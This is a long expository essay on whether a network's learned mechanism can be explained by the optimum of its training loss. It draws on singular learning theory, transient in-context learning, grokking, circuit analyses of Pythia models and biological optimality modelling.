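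Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two in a small neural network that must reconstruct six inputs, only one of them active at a time, after passing them through two hidden units. The network assigns each input a direction in a plane, and at several stationary points these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because three more weights must take particular values, and each adds ½.

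The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This strongly supports the Bayesian theory in a network small enough to check.

They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed level near one known stationary point, then dropped quickly and levelled off near another. At each drop, the estimated λ rose. Some estimates were negative at highly degenerate points, but their order was still right. Broadly, SGD moved from high loss and low λ to low loss and high λ, as the posterior does when n grows, but the endpoints differed. At 1,000 examples the posterior favours the hexagon, yet Chen and colleagues never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon.

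They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one stationary point to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for most of the moves they saw and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not predict which of the posterior's moves a training run will make, so knowing the free energies is not enough to explain where the run ends.

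### A tempered posterior

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) provides the closest theoretical link so far. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which regions of low loss are the pores. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, it derives a steady state in which the probability of a setting w is proportional to e^(−L(w)/D), where D measures how easily the weights move. The posterior with a uniform prior is proportional to e^(−nL(w)), so the steady state is a tempered posterior, meaning the posterior raised to the power 1/(nD) and rescaled. If n is 1,000 and D is 0.002, the power is ½. A setting whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's is then about 22,000 times as probable under the posterior, but only about 150 times as probable in SGD's steady state.

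To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and sorted the solutions into clusters. The clusters had different probabilities under SGD and under the approximate posterior, but the two distributions almost coincided after a correction for tempering. The correction depends on a length scale that they chose to fit the results best, so the close match is less surprising.

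They also measured how far the weights of larger networks move. For three small language models, the distance grew as a power of time with an exponent between 0.32 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for a random walk. In the theory, this exponent is d/(2λ), where d describes how quickly the run spreads through the available volume. But they obtained d by fitting the measured distances, so the good fits show only that distance follows a power law, not that λ controls it.

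The paper's main result assumes that a steady state exists. The derivation also assumes large batches and does not fully cover Adam. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that label noise could produce a permanent flow through weight space instead of an equilibrium of this kind. Developers train language models with adaptive optimizers and stop while the loss is still falling, so for these models the result so far only suggests what a longer run might approach.

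### Stages in the training of transformers

Hoogland and colleagues did not need a steady state, because they used λ̂ to follow changes during training. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights and a second transformer, with about 50,000, that had to infer a linear relation from examples in its input. Then they estimated λ at many checkpoints and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. This divided each run into five stages. For the language model they were:

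| Steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads use these to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Four of the five stages coincided with a recognisable change in what the model had learned, and runs from five random starts divided into similar stages. In the second transformer, Hessian-based measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. λ̂ can therefore detect changes that these measures miss and that may be hard to see in the loss.

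Detecting a change does not explain it. The paper's title says that degeneracy "drives" development, but its discussion leaves establishing a causal connection to future work. A model that learns a new mechanism comes to depend on more of its weights, so the new mechanism could be causing the rise in λ̂.

In some stages the estimate of λ fell. In the third and fourth stages of the second transformer, many weights in its normalization layers went to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the decrease. The standard Bayesian account, in which more data shift the posterior toward solutions with lower loss and higher λ, does not predict such stages. A drop in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing.

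### Low λ and simplicity

How much λ explains is disputed even for a Bayesian learner. Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that a function with a low λ need not be simple in any ordinary sense. His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. He set up the parameters so that a complicated polynomial is more degenerate than a plain one that fits the data equally well. Singular learning theory applies to this learner, which is biased towards the complicated polynomial. The theory's guarantee about new data holds on average over problems that suit the learner's bias, and the general theorems don't ensure that this bias suits the real world.

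Defenders of the theory replied that λ measures how hard it is for a particular model to refine weights that are already nearly right, which depends on how the model's weights produce its outputs. They said it was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. In their view, singular learning theory explains much of how a model with more weights than examples can do well on new data at all, but does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on the kinds of data people care about. One defender agreed that popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression about this. The defenders argued that the theory reduces the second, harder question to why networks trained on natural data have low λ.

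Skalse accepted that this reduction is worthwhile and that λ probably correlates with simplicity in real networks. His remaining criticism is that this correlation is a fact about neural networks that someone has to establish separately. An explanation such as "the network learned the simple rule because simple rules are more degenerate" relies on this correlation.

### Large models and inexact degeneracy

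In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the free-energy formula is correct for any fixed network once n is large enough. He objects that real models have many weights, and the number of examples needed could in the worst case grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. He also points out that a slight mismatch between the network and its task can break exact degeneracy by giving a small curvature to a direction that would otherwise be flat, as the term c²w² does in the example above. The limit of infinite data then no longer shows the degeneracy.

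One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a large weight matrix by the product of two narrower ones. The theory predicts a low λ if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In real networks, the singular values often fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th largest. The hundredth is then 16% of the largest and the thousandth 6%, so no gap separates "zero" from "nonzero" values. Vaintrob says that in this case the formula is wrong even about how the free energy grows with n, although he leaves out most of the calculation.

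His other example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo p, as on a clock face. A published analysis of this task treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one shared distribution, and its predictions agree with experiments. In that analysis, the free energy depends on the number of neurons and the shape of the distribution, and no single degenerate minimum determines it.

Vaintrob notes that worst-case mathematical results are often too pessimistic about practice. Lau and colleagues showed that λ̂ can be accurate in a network with 100 million weights, but theirs was a deep linear network, which has exact degeneracy because a change in one matrix can cancel a change in the next. The finite-scale λ of Bushnaq and colleagues is a better answer, since it counts a nearly flat direction as flat at the scale that matters.

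That answer loses part of the original explanation. Watanabe's theorem, which links λ to the posterior and to error on new data, applies to the limiting λ. At a finite scale, λ(ε) still describes how the volume changes near that ε, but comparing the probabilities of two regions also requires the volumes themselves. Vaintrob recommends treating quantities such as λ̂ as physicists treat heat capacity, which they can measure and use without assuming that a particular singularity produces it. On this reading, the measurements by Hoogland and colleagues remain useful even if no minimum lies near the checkpoints.

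## Whether the learned mechanism depends on when training stops

The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in small transformers were changes in what the networks computed, such as attention heads starting to continue sequences from earlier in the text. People who study how a network works usually care more about its mechanism, the steps that turn an input into an output, than about its exact weights. Many weight settings can produce the same mechanism, so the weights may keep changing while the mechanism stays the same. But two mechanisms can give the same answers on all the training data, and training can replace one with the other without changing accuracy on that data.

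### In-context learning that fades

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) showed that a model can lose it during training, although researchers had long assumed that it would last. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled characters and a ninth that the network had to label. Three of the eight were other drawings of the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

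To tell the two strategies apart, they tested the networks on inputs with the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random each time. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right half the time. Accuracy rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues (2022) had used the same settings but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning seemed permanent. Most of the new runs were set to last 50 million steps. Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline, but training on more characters or widening the networks slowed it.

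Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another. Each input contained two labelled characters and a third for the network to label.

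The strategy that replaced in-context learning was to pick whichever of the two labels in the input the network had learned to associate with the third character. This was not pure memorisation, because the network did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the input. To see which strategy determined the answer, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels. Suppose X had label 24 during training and Y had 25, and the input now shows X with 25 and Y with 24, followed by another X. In-context learning gives 25, and the later strategy gives 24. The networks mostly gave the in-context answer early in training and the other answer at the end, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

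For in-context learning, the layer 1 heads attend to the preceding position, so each label's position also holds information about the character before it. The layer 2 heads use this to find the label that follows a matching character, and copy it. In the later strategy, the layer 1 heads attend to their own position instead, and the layer 2 heads find the label that belongs to the character and copy it.

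Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. Putting layer 2 from the end of training into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. When they combined the first half of the network from one checkpoint with the second half from later ones, the network behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint. This is strong evidence that the switch takes place in layer 1, because they changed the network rather than only observing it.

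The shared layer also helps explain why a temporary strategy appears. The network got stuck for a long time on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the finished layer 2 from the ordinary run. The slower strategy therefore helps build layer 2, which is half of the faster strategy.

They describe the competition with a loss of the form

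(A + μ) × B + C,

where A is the error of in-context learning, B is the error of the later strategy, and C penalises having both. Suppose B is 1 before the later strategy has formed. If μ is 0.1, perfect in-context learning leaves a loss of 0.1, while the later strategy can bring the loss to zero. Training therefore reaches the fast strategy first and then moves on to the better one. If μ is 0, either strategy can reach zero, and the faster one stays.

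In the real task, in-context learning is at a slight disadvantage because it must match two different drawings of a character, whereas the later strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching example identical to the drawing the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, but this is weaker evidence because in-context learning had not fully faded there even without the change.

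An explanation by optimum therefore fits the final mechanism, which has the lower loss on the original data, but not the mechanism midway through training, when the network uses in-context learning because it is quicker to learn. Both checkpoints still label the training data correctly, and the fact that correct labels minimise the loss explains those outputs equally well.

### A detour through ridge regression

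Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied a similar switch between two strategies, each with an exact formula, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights to predict y from x, given earlier (x, y) pairs that followed the same noisy linear rule. The rule for each sequence came from a fixed set of M rules, which the network could in principle memorise.

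One strategy is ridge regression on the pairs in the input, which also works for new rules. The other, specialised strategy averages the M training rules, giving most weight to those that fit the pairs best. For any finite M, it has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution.

For example, suppose x is a single number, the only training rules are y = x and y = −x, and the noise has variance 0.125. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.5/1.125 ≈ 0.44. The specialised strategy estimates almost exactly 1, because a slope of −1 would make this pair extremely unlikely. If the true rule is one of the two, 1 is the better estimate, but for a new rule with slope 0.5, the ridge regression estimate is much closer.

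Which strategy the networks used depended on both M and the length of training:

| Number of training rules M | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Heads straight for the specialised strategy | Specialised |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then leaves it | Specialised |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then partly leaves it | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Heads straight for ridge regression | Ridge regression |

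With 16 to 128 rules, networks stopped early could handle new rules, but longer training made them worse at it. With 362 rules or more, the networks kept using ridge regression even though the specialised strategy has a lower loss. Ridge regression is the optimum only when the supply of rules is unlimited.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and λ. As M grows, the specialised strategy's advantage in loss shrinks and its estimated λ rises. This estimate overtakes the one for ridge regression at about the point where detours begin. The explanation fits the middle rows of the table, but a Bayesian learner with enough data would always leave ridge regression eventually. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks with many rules may have lacked the capacity or training time to do so, but they leave the question open. They compared only the networks' predictions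 with the two formulas, so their evidence for a change in the internal computation is less direct than that of Singh and colleagues.

### Grokking

In the experiments described so far, longer training replaced a general strategy with one tied to the training data. In grokking, the general strategy comes later. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. A network trained on some of the p² possible sums soon gets all of those right but fails on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rises abruptly.

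Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what a small transformer does after this change. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, summarise the algorithm as adding rotations. The network represents each number as an angle around a circle, adds the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. Since the formula works for every pair, a network that uses it can add numbers it never saw together in training.

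Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, but accuracy on held-out sums stayed poor for a long time. The estimated λ rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the held-out sums improved.

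They interpret this as a move from a memorising region of low loss to a more degenerate region that generalises. On that view, λ identifies the region a Bayesian learner would favour, but not when gradient descent reaches it. Cullen and colleagues note that when two regions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower λ at every sample size, so it does not explain why a network would memorise first.

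Their formulas do not show that the general solution has the lower λ either. For the main experiment, they give at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for the general solution, but these figures are not comparable. The formula for memorisation leaves out the weights into the hidden units, which it holds fixed. The figure for the general solution applies to a typical solution of its kind, and Cullen and colleagues note that trained networks may have a lower λ. The evidence for a drop in λ therefore comes from the estimates during training.

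In these runs, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness, rose and fell with λ until the networks had learned to generalise. It then began to rise again while λ kept falling, although accuracy no longer changed. The general solution thus became sharper and, by the λ estimate, more degenerate.

### What weight decay adds to the loss

Whether the general solution in grokking is an optimum depends on the objective. The one that Cullen and colleagues write down has two parts:

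error on the training sums + (c/2) × (sum of all squared weights).

The second part is the weight-decay penalty, and c sets its strength. Without the penalty, any weights that fit the training sums exactly are optimal, whatever answers they give for the other sums. The training error alone therefore can't explain why a network ends up with the general algorithm.

The penalty can make the general algorithm the better solution even if it fits the training sums slightly less well. Suppose c is 0.0001 and the two solutions have these values:

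| Solution | Training error | Sum of squared weights | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.001 | 400 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| General | 0.002 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

With these made-up numbers, memorisation minimises the training error and the general algorithm minimises the total. Someone who calls the later network "the optimum" has to mean the minimum of the total, and show that the general algorithm can use smaller weights. A network whose training stopped soon after it reached perfect training accuracy would not be at this optimum, although its training error might be almost zero.

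In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, moderate weight decay also seemed to stop in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as they trained, but too much brought the fading back. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation does. If so, weight decay can change which mechanism is better in the long run, and an explanation of the final mechanism has to include it.

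### Deriving the features of modular addition

Morwani and colleagues supply much of the missing argument about weights for modular addition. They show that the waves in the algorithm follow from maximising the margin, which is the smallest amount, over all p² sums, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score. They fix the overall size of the weights, since otherwise a network could increase the margin by scaling them up. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues connects this to training by showing that, as the weight penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the best solution to the penalised problem approaches the maximum.

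The network has one hidden layer. For inputs a and b, each hidden unit computes (u_a + v_b)² and multiplies this by a weight w_c for each possible answer c. The square contains the product of u_a and v_b. If u_a and v_b are waves in a and b, their product contains a wave that depends on a + b, which the network uses to add.

The proof first finds the best single unit. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Morwani and colleagues show that a unit's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is proportional to the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. If a share s of the unit's squared weights goes to one frequency, that term is proportional to s^1.5. Putting the whole share into one frequency gives 1, whereas splitting it equally between two gives 2 × 0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.71. The best unit therefore uses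 a single frequency.

The proof then combines the units. Under their measure of weight size, which adds up the cubes of the units' lengths, dividing the weights among several frequencies amounts to averaging their scores. For p = 7, the scores are:

| Distance of c from the correct answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
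| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores only 0.38 below the correct one, while with all three, every wrong answer scores 1.17 below it. No mixture can do better, because the wrong answers' scores average −0.17 for every frequency, so the highest of them can't be lower than that. According to the theorem, a wide enough network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency, and each active unit uses just one.

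Trained networks matched this closely. With the activation and penalty from the theorem, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all the strength of each unit's input weights, which was randomly spread across frequencies at the start of training, ended up at a single frequency. Networks with the more common ReLU activation and ordinary weight decay had about 90% of that strength at one frequency.

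This explanation by optimum succeeds even though the theorem describes a limit that no run reaches, since every real run uses a penalty above zero and stops after a finite time. The explanation also rules out real alternatives. Morwani and colleagues constructed weights that get every sum right without using single frequencies, but those weights have a smaller margin. The same method correctly predicted features in two other tasks: determining whether a set of bits contains an even or odd number of −1s, and combining permutations of up to five objects.

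Their theorem covers training on the full table of sums, so it doesn't describe grokking directly. It shows that the wave solution gets the whole table right with the smallest weights for a given margin, but it doesn't compare this solution with a network that has memorised only part of the table, or give a time by which the waves should appear. Morwani and colleagues also note that networks can add with other algorithms built from the same waves, so the features do not fully determine the mechanism.

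### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

The networks discussed so far learned artificial tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for changes of mechanism in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. They identified circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a task nearly as well as the whole. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full network's performance when they fed the rest of the network misleading information.

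Their most detailed results concern sentences such as "After John and Mary arrived, John handed a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads then copy the remaining one. A separate group of heads lowers the score of the repeated name.

Individual heads did not keep these roles. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. A head that helped with a different task, choosing a later year, lost its function near the end of training while another took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

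Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stayed the same by identifying the relevant heads again at each checkpoint. For each step of the algorithm, they disabled the heads responsible and measured the damage as a percentage of the damage from disabling everything that could feed into that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, this percentage was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. It did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

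This is good evidence that a mechanism can persist while the weights change, provided "mechanism" means the sequence of steps and not the particular heads. An explanation that named the head would have stopped being true between 10 billion and 40 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one of the four tasks, and all the models came from one family. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently. In the circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the set of components changed considerably even late in training.

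Stopping much earlier would still have mattered, because the name-mover heads appeared between about 2 and 8 billion tokens at every model size. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per weight. For the model with 160 million weights, it would end at 3.2 billion tokens, when this circuit might be incomplete. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, it would end at 56 billion tokens, well after the circuit had formed.

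### When the stopping time matters

The mechanism depends on the stopping time when a network can learn an adequate mechanism quickly and, more slowly, one that gives a lower value of the whole objective, including any weight penalty. The clearest evidence is the experiment in which Singh and colleagues removed the handicap of in-context learning, the faster of two strategies. The network and both strategies were unchanged, but the slower strategy no longer had an advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

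The experiments by Carroll and colleagues show that a strategy's advantage also has to be large enough for the network to adopt it before training stops. With 362 training rules, the specialised strategy was still better, but the networks never adopted it. In such a case, the mechanism can look settled for the whole run without being the optimum.

The name-completion circuit in Pythia may have lasted because no other mechanism does the task better. The correct name depends on the sentence, so a model can't store the answer in its weights. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and this explanation would not apply to facts or phrases that a model could either copy from its input or memorise.

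In-context learning could in principle fade in large language models as it did in the small ones. In 2023, Singh and colleagues warned that developers who train small models for very long might lose it without noticing. They had not tested large language models. They also found that having many different items and a mix of common and rare ones, as ordinary language does, delays the decline. The 2025 paper cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025) for signs that earlier mechanisms influence later ones in larger language models too.

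Researchers can tell whether a mechanism will last by testing several checkpoints on inputs for which it and a possible replacement would give different answers, as with the swapped labels. A flat training loss or perfect training accuracy is not enough, because the replacement may give the same answers on the training data. To design the test inputs, researchers have to know what the replacement might be. Singh and colleagues identified the later strategy in their small network only because they also tested inputs that contained the correct label next to the wrong character.

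## Whether an explanation by optimum needs the network to be at the optimum

Real training runs oscillate, stop early or drift, so Premise 2 of the argument against explanation by optimum is true. But this undermines the explanations only if they require the network to be at or near the optimum in the respect that matters, which is Premise 1. Defenders can reply that trained networks are near enough, or that training reaches an optimum of something other than the loss. They can also point out that biologists explain traits with optimality models although no population is exactly at an optimum.

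### Near the optimum in what respect

The case for nearness is strongest for explanations by value, because a low enough cross-entropy loss forces the outputs close to the best ones. If "rain" follows a phrase 30% of the time and the model gives it probability p, the loss on that phrase exceeds the lowest possible value by

0.3 log(0.3/p) + 0.7 log(0.7/(1 − p)),

which is zero only at p = 0.3. The model's total excess loss is the average of such terms over the data. Suppose the total is 0.01. If the phrase makes up a tenth of the data, its own excess can be at most 0.1, and that happens only if every other output is perfect.

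| Phrase's share of the data | Largest possible excess | Outputs this allows |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.005 to 0.89 |

Real phrases are far rarer than 1 in 100, so a nearly optimal loss guarantees very little about any single output. It does guarantee that most outputs, weighted by how often they occur, are close to their best values.

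Similarly, in biology, Orzack and Sober (1994) point out in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* that a population can show the predicted mix of behaviours even if no individual behaves optimally. If an optimality model predicts behaviour A 30% of the time, 30% of the animals might always do A, or every animal might do A 30% of the time. Each animal has the optimal strategy only in the second case, so a claim about individuals requires data on individuals. Likewise, a language model whose output averages 0.3 over many phrases could give 0.6 after half of them and 0 after the rest.

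Nearness in loss is an even poorer guide to the mechanism. Imagine a network with two inputs, a and b, and the output ua + vb, where u and v are its weights. In every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, so the loss is ½(u + v − 1)². Compare two checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (u, v) | (0.98, 0) | (0, 0.98) |
| Loss | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
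| Distance to the nearest minimum | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Output on the training examples | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Output when a = 1 and b = 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

Checkpoint A uses only the first input and checkpoint B only the second. The Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere, so the checkpoints also have the same sharpness, and each has one flat direction. Loss, distance to a minimum, sharpness and degeneracy therefore don't distinguish the two mechanisms.

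A defender could require not only a low loss but also weights close to one particular minimum. This helps because a network's output changes continuously with its weights, so a checkpoint close enough to a given minimum gives nearly the same output as that minimum on any given input. But the loss does not determine which minimum the weights should be close to. Checkpoint A is close to (0.99, 0.01) and checkpoint B is close to (0.01, 0.99), and both of those minima are perfect solutions. Nearness to a minimum explains a feature of the network only if all the minima that training could have approached share that feature. In this example, networks at these minima give the same output on the training data but differ in how much they depend on a and b.

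It is also hard to say how near the optimum a system must be for the explanation to hold. A review of *Adaptationism and Optimality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an essay by Herre, Machado and West on fig wasps, whose sex ratios fit an optimality model qualitatively but seldom quantitatively. Herre, Machado and West argue that such results are hard to interpret unless someone also tests the model's assumptions. Orzack and Sober call qualitative tests a very weak exercise.

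The rarest phrase in the stopping-time example supports their argument. The model gives "rain" a probability of 0.495 if the word follows the phrase 30% of the time, and would give it 0.502 if the word followed 60% of the time. The output moves in the same direction as the optimum, but in both cases it depends almost entirely on where training started.

### Explaining with models that leave things out

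No real population satisfies the assumptions of an optimality model. Such models often assume that the population is infinite, that offspring inherit their parents' behaviour perfectly, and that selection pressures never change (Rice 2013, *Moving Beyond Causes*). If a model with these assumptions can explain how long dung flies mate, a defender of explanation by optimum can ask why a model of training must include the learning rate and the stopping time.

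Orzack and Sober's answer is that leaving these things out is legitimate under a certain condition. They call an optimality model censored because natural selection is the only evolutionary force in it. The model omits mutation, migration and drift, which is the random change in how common a trait is from one generation to the next. They distinguish three claims that someone might make about a trait:

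- Selection played some role in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause.
- Selection is sufficient to explain it, and the trait is the best of the available alternatives.

Suppose one form of a gene has a small disadvantage s in a population of N breeding individuals. Drift has a much larger effect than selection when 2Ns is far below 1, as when N = 1,000 and s = 0.00001. Selection then plays a role, but biologists can ignore it when they predict the average trait. When 2Ns is about 1, they must account for both selection and drift, so selection is important but not sufficient. The third claim requires the censored model to fit the data so well that adding the omitted factors would not significantly improve its predictions.

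In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (2017) consider this definition and the proposed test seriously flawed. Their dispute with Orzack and Sober is about how to judge the importance of selection across evolution as a whole. Whichever side is right, the distinction between an important cause and a sufficient explanation is useful for networks. The loss is an important cause of almost everything a trained network does, since without it the weights would still be random. An explanation by optimum makes the third, much stronger claim, that the loss is sufficient to explain what the network does.

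Potochnik (2008) argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom intend the third claim. In what she calls the weak use of an optimality model, the model only has to represent the effect of selection correctly, and the trait need not be at an optimum.

Her example is a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in a host animal. If the host contains no other brood, a female's sons will compete with one another for mates, so she does best with few sons. If another female has already laid eggs there, she should produce more sons, how many depending on the relative sizes of the two broods. Orzack found that real wasps fit this prediction poorly. He suggested that the second female detects a chemical trace of the first only imprecisely, and may miss it if the first brood is small. Although the optimality model's prediction failed, the model showed the direction of selection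 and what else needed explaining.

Researchers can use the optimum of a loss in the same way. If the best output is 0.3 and the network gives 0.495, the difference shows where something other than the loss has determined the result.

This use does not require the network to be at an optimum, but it also gives up much of what the defender wanted. Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, describes a population in which selection favours one trait while the animals have another, because the necessary genetic variation never arose. Facts about selection alone then do not explain the trait they have. She proposes two criteria for an adequate explanation of an outcome E:

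P(E | cited causes) ≈ P(E | all causes)

P(E | cited causes and k) ≈ P(E | cited causes), for every omitted cause k.

Under the second criterion, she allows an explanation to leave out many causes, as long as none of them, alone or in combination, would drastically change how probable the outcome was.

Even the weak use is limited to optima that the process could plausibly reach. Potochnik considers kangaroos, which might do better if they ran on two legs. The first small changes toward running would make them worse at leaping, so running is unlikely to evolve, and a model that names it as the optimum is of little interest. Similarly, a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate may have a lower loss than any point where the run can settle, but that does not make it a useful explanation of where the run went.

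### Whether the explanation is causal

Potochnik regards optimality models as causal explanations that concentrate on one part of the causal process. Rice denies this. The dung-fly model relies largely on a tradeoff, since a male cannot search for other females while he is mating. This tradeoff is not an event in the flies' history, and Rice argues that it is not a cause at all. He also thinks the model's idealizations distort the real causes too much for it to describe them accurately.

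Rice's account still requires the model to represent the important constraints and tradeoffs accurately, and to include accurate assumptions about why the system should be expected to reach the optimum. He allows these assumptions to misdescribe the steps the system takes, as long as it behaves in the long run as if it were optimizing. In an earlier paper, he also argued that a correct prediction is not enough for an explanation, because a model can predict the right trait without representing anything that explains it. So his view does not support explaining a network by a minimum that training would not have reached.

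Târziu (2019) argues in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism* that Rice needs a separate reason to think optimality models explain. On the causal view, they explain because they describe causes, so if Rice is right that they do not describe causes, the natural conclusion is that they do not explain. Rice's later paper links explanation with showing why an outcome was to be expected. Târziu replies that this is far too broad, since any prediction method with a good record gives a reason to expect something. Rice cannot appeal to the judgement of biologists either, because they disagree about whether optimality models explain.

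This criticism is fair, and networks provide an example. The formulas for a language model's final loss, fitted to hundreds of training runs, give good grounds to expect a particular loss from a new run, but they do not by themselves explain why the loss depends on size and data in that way.

Kuorikoski (2007), in *Explaining with Equilibria*, suggests a better reason to count equilibrium explanations as explanatory. He uses an account of causation developed by the philosopher James Woodward, on which causes are things that would change the outcome if someone intervened on them. Changing the starting population makes no difference to Fisher's sex ratio, but changing the cost of raising sons does. If C₁ is the average cost of a son and C₂ that of a daughter, the share of males at equilibrium is

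C₂/(C₁ + C₂).

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the equilibrium share of sons is one half. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, the share is one third. The explanation leaves out the history of any particular population but shows what the equilibrium depends on, which on Woodward's account is causal information.

Rice doubts that this works for biology, because nobody could change a single tradeoff in an evolving population while leaving everything else alone. The objection is much weaker for networks, because researchers can change the training data, the loss, the learning rate or the random start separately and retrain.

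### Testing whether an idealization is harmless

These accounts differ on causation but lead to the same practical test. An idealization is harmless if removing it would not change the feature being explained. An explanation by optimum typically leaves out the starting weights, the step size, the noise and the stopping time. To apply the test, researchers vary these factors over the range used in real training and check whether the feature stays the same.

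Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. The number of layers in a network also stays the same when the learning rate changes, but the loss does not explain it. Kuorikoski's point adds the missing requirement that the feature should also change as the explanation predicts when someone changes the objective.

For example, with the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)², the output passes the test but the sharpness fails it. The first row gives a long run from (2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, and each other row changes one thing about that run.

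| Change to the run | Final output xy | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.42 |
| Learning rate of 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Start at (4, 1) | 1.00 | 13.3 |
| Stop after two steps | 0.64 | 4.07 |
| Correct output of 2 instead of 1 | 2.00 | 5.49 |

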